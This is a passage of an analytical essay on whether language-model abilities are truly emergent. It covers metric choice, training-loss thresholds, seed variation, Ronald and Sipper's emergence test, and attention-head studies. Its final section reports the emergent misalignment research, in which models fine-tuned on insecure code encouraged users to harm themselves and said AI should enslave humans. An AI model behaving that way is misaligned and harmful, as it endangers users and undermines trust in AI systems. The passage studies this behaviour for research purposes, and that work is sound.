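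Berti and colleagues also object to the larger test's graphs, whose logarithmic vertical axis makes a rise from 10% to nearly 100% look no bigger than a rise from 1% to 10%. They see a real jump there, and the numbers support this. That weakens the suggestion that the sharpness disappears with better statistics. But Schaeffer and colleagues expected accuracy to climb steeply once p was high, so the jump does not refute their explanation of the climb.

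According to Berti and colleagues' survey, performance still jumps under continuous or partial-credit metrics on tasks including modified arithmetic, questions about the periodic table, translation from French to English, and transcription from the phonetic alphabet. This evidence looks more serious, and it would refute the claim that such metrics always smooth the curve.

One of those metrics, however, is BLEU, which compares short runs of words in the output with a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BLEU is discontinuous. In its usual form, it can give zero to a perfect three-word answer because the answer contains no run of four words. In their simulations, small changes in the error rate per token produced sharp changes in BLEU. A jump in BLEU is therefore weak evidence against their argument, even though BLEU gives partial credit.

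The survey's remaining complaint concerns the "emergence score", which Schaeffer and colleagues used for a first count before turning to the hand-labelled list. They took the formula from the BIG-Bench researchers. When performance improves overall, the score is

(highest performance − lowest performance) / √(median of the squared differences between neighbouring models)

By this count, at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. Berti and colleagues report that the cutoff was a score of 100, which they think is too strict. In their example, four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The differences are 5, 10 and 70, and the square root of the median squared difference is 10. Dividing the range of scores, 85, by 10 gives an emergence score of only 8.5, though most people would call the last step a jump. Berti and colleagues propose counting scores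 from 20 upwards, but their example would fail that cutoff too, so the problem may be the formula as much as the cutoff. The objection weakens the count of 5 in 39 but doesn't affect the 92% figure, which came from the hand-labelled cases.

### Thresholds in the training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained their own models, which let them examine far more points along each curve. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. About every 43 billion tokens, they saved a copy of each model and tested it on twelve sets of questions in English and Chinese. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch.

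"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" (2024) plotted performance on twelve question sets against training loss instead of the number of parameters, and models of different sizes fell on the same curve. On eight of the sets, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, two of school and professional exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved.

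Du and colleagues also rescored the exam questions with two continuous metrics, the probability the model gave the correct option and the Brier score. The threshold remained under both. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, as one would expect if emergence were a mirage, but Du and colleagues have a good explanation. A model that knows nothing and gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 gets a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, where lower is better. A confidently wrong model scores worse, so it can improve to 0.75 just by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. The models did better than 0.75 only at the threshold.

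Du and colleagues' reply is the strongest objection to Schaeffer and colleagues' rescoring of LaMDA, since a smooth Brier curve can hide the point at which a model begins to do better than chance. It also refutes any general claim that continuous metrics remove thresholds. It has less bearing on whether abilities appear suddenly, because performance climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. It does not address the arithmetic results, because Du and colleagues did not rescore their mathematical problems with continuous metrics.

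Their results also count against defining emergence by model size, since a small model can reach the same loss as a larger one by training on more text. They propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. The figure of 2.2 does not apply to other laboratories' models, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the developers divide it into tokens.

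Two other studies report abrupt changes under continuous measures. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into a large amount of web text. As the models grew, they abruptly began to learn the biographies, even when the researchers measured learning by loss. That challenges the premise that p rises smoothly on every task. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. The jumps are signs that something in the models reorganised, but these measures don't track success at a task, so they bear only indirectly on emergent abilities.

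### The same size, different outcomes

A typical scaling curve uses one training run for each model size. But each run depends on a number called the seed, which determines the model's random starting weights and the random order of its training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when only the seed changes.

In one experiment, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, most models either learned a method that worked on the longer numbers or failed. A larger share of runs succeeded as the models grew, so the average score rose fairly gradually, while the most common score jumped from low to high. A researcher with only one run per size could have seen either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending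 on the seeds.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. This measure is still harsh, because a single bad token determines it. Their experiment with existing language models is a better answer to the objection that the metric creates the split. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the final layers to random values, and retrained each model 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's runs split into two groups. Some never learned to give a valid answer, and others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The ordinary loss on the questions also had more than one peak, and a statistical test put the probability of so clear a split at less than one in a thousand if there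 were really only one peak. All the larger model's runs were in the better group.

These results count against both sides. Schaeffer and colleagues had attributed sharp changes mainly to scoring, but individual models here either learned something or did not, however the researchers scored them. Wei and colleagues had written of a critical threshold of scale, yet some models succeeded while others of the same size failed. The addition experiment did show a minimum size, since no model with fewer than three layers succeeded, but that minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

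The evidence comes from small models and from larger ones that the researchers partly reset. Nobody has trained a model of GPT-3's size hundreds of times to see whether the runs would split in the same way on arithmetic. In the Qwen experiment, much of the difference between the groups came from learning the format of a multiple-choice answer, which is a modest ability.

Sun and Wang (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, took the opposite approach and compared models that other people had already trained. They analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. This counts against the idea that an ability appears at the same size across language models in general. It is weaker evidence against jumps within a single model family, because models from different developers may jump at different sizes, and pooling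 them would make the overall improvement look gradual.

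## What the test says about neural networks and language models

In 2000 Ronald and Sipper, two of the test's inventors, applied it to neural networks much simpler than today's language models. They considered classifiers, networks that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A handwriting recogniser, for example, takes pen strokes and outputs a character.

The researchers' L1 covers the formula each unit applies to its inputs, the pattern of connections between units, and the weights on those connections. Their L2 covers only inputs and the classes the network assigns to them. The observer knows everything in L1 but is still surprised that the network can classify patterns that were not in its training data. The researchers judged classifiers emergent because the observer cannot fully explain this ability.

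Ronald and Sipper repeated the verdict in 2001 and added that the observer cannot predict the behaviour "without exact computation". This criterion is close to Bedau's weak emergence, but it is easy to meet. People understand long multiplication, yet nobody can predict the product of two twenty-digit numbers without exact computation. The verdict on classifiers therefore has to rest on the failure to explain their behaviour.

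### Surprises an engineer can plan for

Ronald and Sipper asked how engineers could responsibly sell products that they could not explain. Classical engineering, they wrote, aims for "unsurprise". A civil engineer building a motel can predict from theory how it will behave. Someone who builds with neural networks must accept "unsurprising surprise", in which the network works as expected but its builder cannot explain why. They compared this to planning your own surprise birthday party. "Surprising surprise" means being taken completely aback, which in engineering is nearly always bad.

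They illustrate this with an invented story. An engineer trains a network to spot known troublemakers at the entrance to a city hall. It recognises 98.5% of faces in the laboratory but only 2.3% on its first day at the door. The engineer eventually traces the failure to a change in the lighting, which explains it in L2 terms. The engineer still does not know what went wrong in L1 terms, among the units and weights, and can only retrain the network on site.

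But the engineer could not have explained the 98.5% in L1 terms either. The gap between L1 and L2 was equally wide on both days, and only the engineer's astonishment differed. The phrase "unsurprising surprise" suggests that the third condition is more about explanation than feeling.

Ronald and Sipper also proposed using the test to decide how closely a product should be checked before launch. A product of classical engineering would need only minimal checks, while any technology diagnosed as emergent would trigger a stringent review of how the company had tested it. They mention the Apple Newton, a handheld computer whose handwriting recogniser became a national joke in the comic strip *Doonesbury*. The rule is sensible but coarse, since it would send every neural-network classifier to review without specifying what reviewers should look for. In the story, a trial under the city hall's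 own lights would have exposed the fault without anyone having to explain the network's weights.

### What counts as the design of a trained network

Nobody seems to have applied the test to a language model in published work. The rest of this section extends Ronald and Sipper's reasoning about classifiers to language models, and neither they nor Capcarrère has endorsed the result.

The design condition is hard to apply to neural networks. Somebody wrote every rule that Langton's ant follows, but the developers of a language model do not write its weights. They write its architecture, training objective and training procedure, and they choose the data. Ronald and Sipper put the weights in L1 anyway. They did notice the oddity, remarking that the goals and procedures of training are "fully described in the L2 language". For example, an engineer specifies that faces should be labelled correctly,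 and training finds weights that do this.

If L1 includes only what people wrote, the observer lacks much of what determines the network's behaviour, and any surprise might come from that ignorance. Ronald and Sipper's wider L1 avoids this problem, but it stretches both the word "designer" and the requirement that the observer be fully aware of the design. Nobody can keep GPT-3's 175 billion weights in mind, so for a large network, being aware of the design can only mean being able to look up any part of it.

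Most outsiders know too little about commercial language models to qualify as observers in the test. Companies often keep the models' weights private, and *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) points out that the training data are typically unknown as well. A user amazed by such a model is like a laboratory visitor amazed by a program they have never read. The company's own researchers might qualify as observers. Outsiders come closer with open models such as Pythia, whose developers published the weights from 154 points in each training run.

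There is also more reason to call language models emergent than classifiers, because their initial training objective differs from what observers say they do. A face recogniser is trained to recognise faces, and an observer describes it the same way. A language model is first trained to predict the next token, but an observer says that it adds, translates or writes code.

### Two surprises about addition

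GPT-3's three-digit addition surprised people because the score jumped from 8% to 80% at the largest model size, and because a network trained to predict the next token could add at all. The emergence test treats these two surprises differently.

The jump is a comparison between several systems, whereas the test concerns the behaviour of one. If the whole family of models is generously counted as the system, the metric is part of L2, because it belongs to the observer's description. Schaeffer and colleagues then argue, in effect, that a different L2 would show no jump. For example, the sum 556 plus 497 has a four-digit answer, 1053. If each digit were right or wrong independently, getting about 32%, 53% and 95% of individual digits right would produce accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% on such answers. The figures are only illustrative, but an observer who works them out will find the leap much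 less strange. Where the metric accounts for a jump in this way, the surprise is evanescent and the jump fails the test.

Giving partial credit makes the curve smoother but does not explain how the network gets even one digit right. Someone with GPT-3's weights in 2022 could have run the network and obtained 1053, but could not have explained how the weights produced that answer. So an ability that improves smoothly with scale may pass the emergence test even though it is not an emergent ability in Wei and colleagues' sense.

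A sharp jump can also fail the test for reasons unrelated to the metric. Krakauer and colleagues mention a program that works only when it is complete. Its performance jumps when the programmer adds the final control loop, but the jump isn't surprising because the programmer knows exactly what caused it.

It is unclear how surprising it should be that a language model can add at all. Berti and colleagues note that some researchers call any capability emergent if it develops implicitly during next-token training. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, are suspicious of this usage. They found that researchers use the word in other ways besides the definitions of Wei and colleagues and of Schaeffer and colleagues. Researchers also call a property emergent if a model has it without being explicitly trained for it or, almost the opposite, if the model learned it from its training data.

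The phrase "without explicit training" is also ambiguous. It might mean that the training data contained nothing relevant, or only that the developers did not know what it contained. If the developers' ignorance is enough for emergence, Rogers and Luccioni write, training a language model is "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". ChatGPT's plausible but often illegal chess moves are unsurprising, since the web is full of chess transcripts. If emergence requires that the training data contain nothing relevant, someone has to show that it doesn't, and Rogers and Luccioni knew of no case where anyone had. They did not think a newly written benchmark was sufficient proof, because its questions might closely resemble something in the training text.

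The emergence test already excludes surprise that comes from not knowing the data, provided the data count as part of the design. The web contains plenty of worked sums, and a model that has to predict what follows "556 + 497 =" does better if it can add. This explains why training would favour addition, but not how the finished network adds. There are only 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and if somebody showed that a model had stored all the answers, the L1–L2 gap would close and its addition would fail the test. Its addition would pass if the model computed the sums by a method its observers could not work out.

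The test is much worse at separating one network from another. Rogers and Luccioni accept that language models are emergent in roughly the philosophers' sense, because researchers cannot yet explain the information in the models from their weights. But they add that this is true of most deep-learning models, including a simple network that classifies the sentiment of a text. Ronald and Sipper's verdict on classifiers likewise does little to distinguish language models from simpler networks. They also remarked that when people can specify a task only vaguely, "any solution to that task will be surprising" and so will pass. This would include language models, because responding well to whatever people type is an extremely vague task.

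### Emergence as explained or unexplained behaviour

Krakauer and colleagues think emergence requires a new and more compact description that still predicts what the system does. They think neither unexpectedness nor a sudden jump has much to do with it. Their model case is fluid dynamics, where an engineer can predict a flow from properties such as mass and pressure without following each molecule. For a language model, they want evidence of such compact variables inside the network, so good benchmark performance is not enough.

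Krakauer and colleagues' closest example among language-model-style networks is OthelloGPT. Researchers trained it only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it contained a representation of the board, which nobody had given it. Krakauer and colleagues treat this as a possible case of emergence, but they hesitate because another study described the internal model as a large "bag of heuristics" and there was only weak evidence that the network used the representation to predict legal moves.

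If someone discovered a compact procedure by which a network adds, Krakauer and colleagues would count the discovery as evidence that the network's addition is emergent. Under the 1999 test, the same discovery would help the observer bridge the L1–L2 gap, so the addition might no longer qualify as emergent. Krakauer and colleagues' label is more stable because it depends on a successful explanation rather than the lack of one, and researchers must look inside the network before using it. But the label doesn't help with flagging behaviour that nobody can explain yet, which is what Ronald and Sipper's launch review requires.

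Krakauer and colleagues have a good reason for distrusting surprise about language models. Nobody knows how much information about the world written language contains, so nobody can say how surprising it is that a model acquires some piece of it. This is a reason to discount surprise at what a model has learned, but it applies less to the surprise of an observer who has the weights and cannot explain how they produce the model's abilities.

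They also disagree with the test about designers. The test requires a designer, but they note that engineers aim for the behaviour of the things they make, and people rarely call such behaviour emergent. No one, by contrast, built the electrical properties of quartz into it. If training has in effect programmed a behaviour into a network, they would hardly call that behaviour emergent.

The philosopher Vladimír Havlík's view is closer to Ronald and Sipper's verdict. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) observes that people fully understand the arithmetic each artificial neuron performs, but have no analytical way to derive the network's abilities from its neurons or to trace those abilities back to the neurons. Havlík calls this "creation without understanding", but admits that the phrase exaggerates.

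Havlík considers the abilities emergent whichever metric people use, and offers a thought experiment that is a good objection to Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence by scale. If researchers had only ever built large models, they would never have seen small ones fail, so they could not have made the comparison the definition requires. The abilities would still have arisen in the same way.

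The argument's stronger claim is less convincing. Havlík holds that nobody can deduce a network's general abilities from a detailed description of its neurons, even in principle, and suggests that training may play the role that simulation plays in Bedau's account. The supporting evidence includes an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion altered the outcome as much as choosing a whole new set of starting weights. Such sensitivity makes it hard to predict which network training will produce, but it does not prevent someone from studying the finished network and finding out how it works.

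### Is the gap closing?

Researchers have begun to do this for some very simple abilities. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs for each size. One task was to continue a sequence that had started to repeat. The probability a model gave to the right token stayed very low for much of training, then shot up between one saved copy of the model and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the jump. Its timing varied from run to run, and some of the smaller models never learned the task.

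The jump coincided with changes in the models' attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. In the repetition task, one head came to attend to the previous token, and another found the item to copy. To test whether these changes mattered, Baherwani and colleagues inserted attention patterns from just after the jump into the copy of the model saved just before it. Patterns from 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. The researchers had chosen those heads for their effect on the same prompt, which somewhat exaggerates the result, but the intervention is still much better evidence than the timing alone.

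They also trained networks to predict cellular automata in which each cell's colour depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With rows of 512 cells, the networks made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers biased attention towards the three relevant cells, learning began almost immediately. The rule was no harder in long rows, but the networks had failed to learn which cells to attend to.

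An observer who knows about the two heads can largely explain how a model continues a repeated sequence, much as the picture of tennis balls in a tube explains the sorting rule. By the test's standards, this ability counts less and less as emergent, even though it appears abruptly. That is not yet true of more demanding abilities. Baherwani and colleagues say they do not know whether their findings extend to those abilities or to models with more than a billion parameters.

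Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used one of these attention patterns as an early warning. Howe trained 30 small networks that differed only in their random seed and recorded when each learned to continue repeated sequences, which happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. In every run, a head that attends to the previous token formed first, typically 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of training. The runs formed this head in almost exactly the same order as they gained the ability. Training loss predicted that order equally well, but only about 50 steps ahead.

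Howe then settled on a rule for forecasting when the ability would appear and tested it on new networks. The rule's 300-step intervals contained the actual moment in all 10 runs with a changed network and training text, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. But when Howe built a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, the rule gave false alarms in all 10 runs where the ability could not develop. Adding a second signal, based on the networks' behaviour, eliminated the false alarms.

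This is strong evidence that an abrupt ability can be predictable, at least for one ability with a known precursor in small networks. Predicting when an ability will arrive doesn't explain it, though. Howe found that the warning tends to come about 84% of the way to the ability's appearance, but does not know why. An observer with Howe's rule would have little to be surprised about under the recorded-expectations variant, but would still have to explain how the heads produce the behaviour under the original test.

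### Did anyone expect emergent misalignment?

Researchers rarely ask people what they expect before announcing a result, but Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) did so for *Emergent Misalignment*. They further trained language models on a narrow task, writing insecure code. Some of the models then behaved badly on unrelated subjects, encouraging users to harm themselves or stating that AI should enslave humans.

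Owain Evans, a member of the team, told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that they had run "a little survey" asking people to predict the result without revealing it, and that the respondents did not expect it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, says the respondents were experts and found the result "highly unexpected". Such a survey is close to the variant that Ronald and colleagues sketched, and is better than a researcher's later report of having been amazed. But Evans gave no figures, and without the questions and answers a third person cannot check how much of the respondents' surprise was justified.

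It helps to ask people whether a result would surprise them before they see it, because it is much easier to find something unsurprising afterwards. In *Nature*'s published reviews of *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, one referee called the result "very surprising". Another, writing after seeing the result, said it "isn't surprising", because earlier work had found a single internal direction that governs whether models refuse requests, so narrow training could plausibly weaken refusal everywhere.

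The referee's explanation also fits the evidence poorly, because the models trained on insecure code had not simply lost their tendency to refuse. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report that these models typically still refused explicitly harmful requests. Models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned.

The same referee objected to the word "emergent", citing Krakauer and colleagues. The team defended it with Wei and colleagues' definition. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, the team notes that the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o and almost absent in GPT-4o-mini, but concedes that it is difficult to show that weaker models are wholly incapable of it. The team adds that, to its knowledge, nobody had predicted such behaviour. This last argument is closer to the 1999 test than to a definition based on scale.

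The result of the test would still depend on whether the observers knew the design. Outsiders did not know GPT-4o's, because its weights are private. The effect also appeared in Qwen-Coder-32B, whose weights anyone can inspect, so a suitable observer could at least try to explain it there. The team's replies to the referees cite later research that has begun some of this work, finding internal features associated with a "toxic persona" and showing that adjusting such features could increase or reduce the misalignment.
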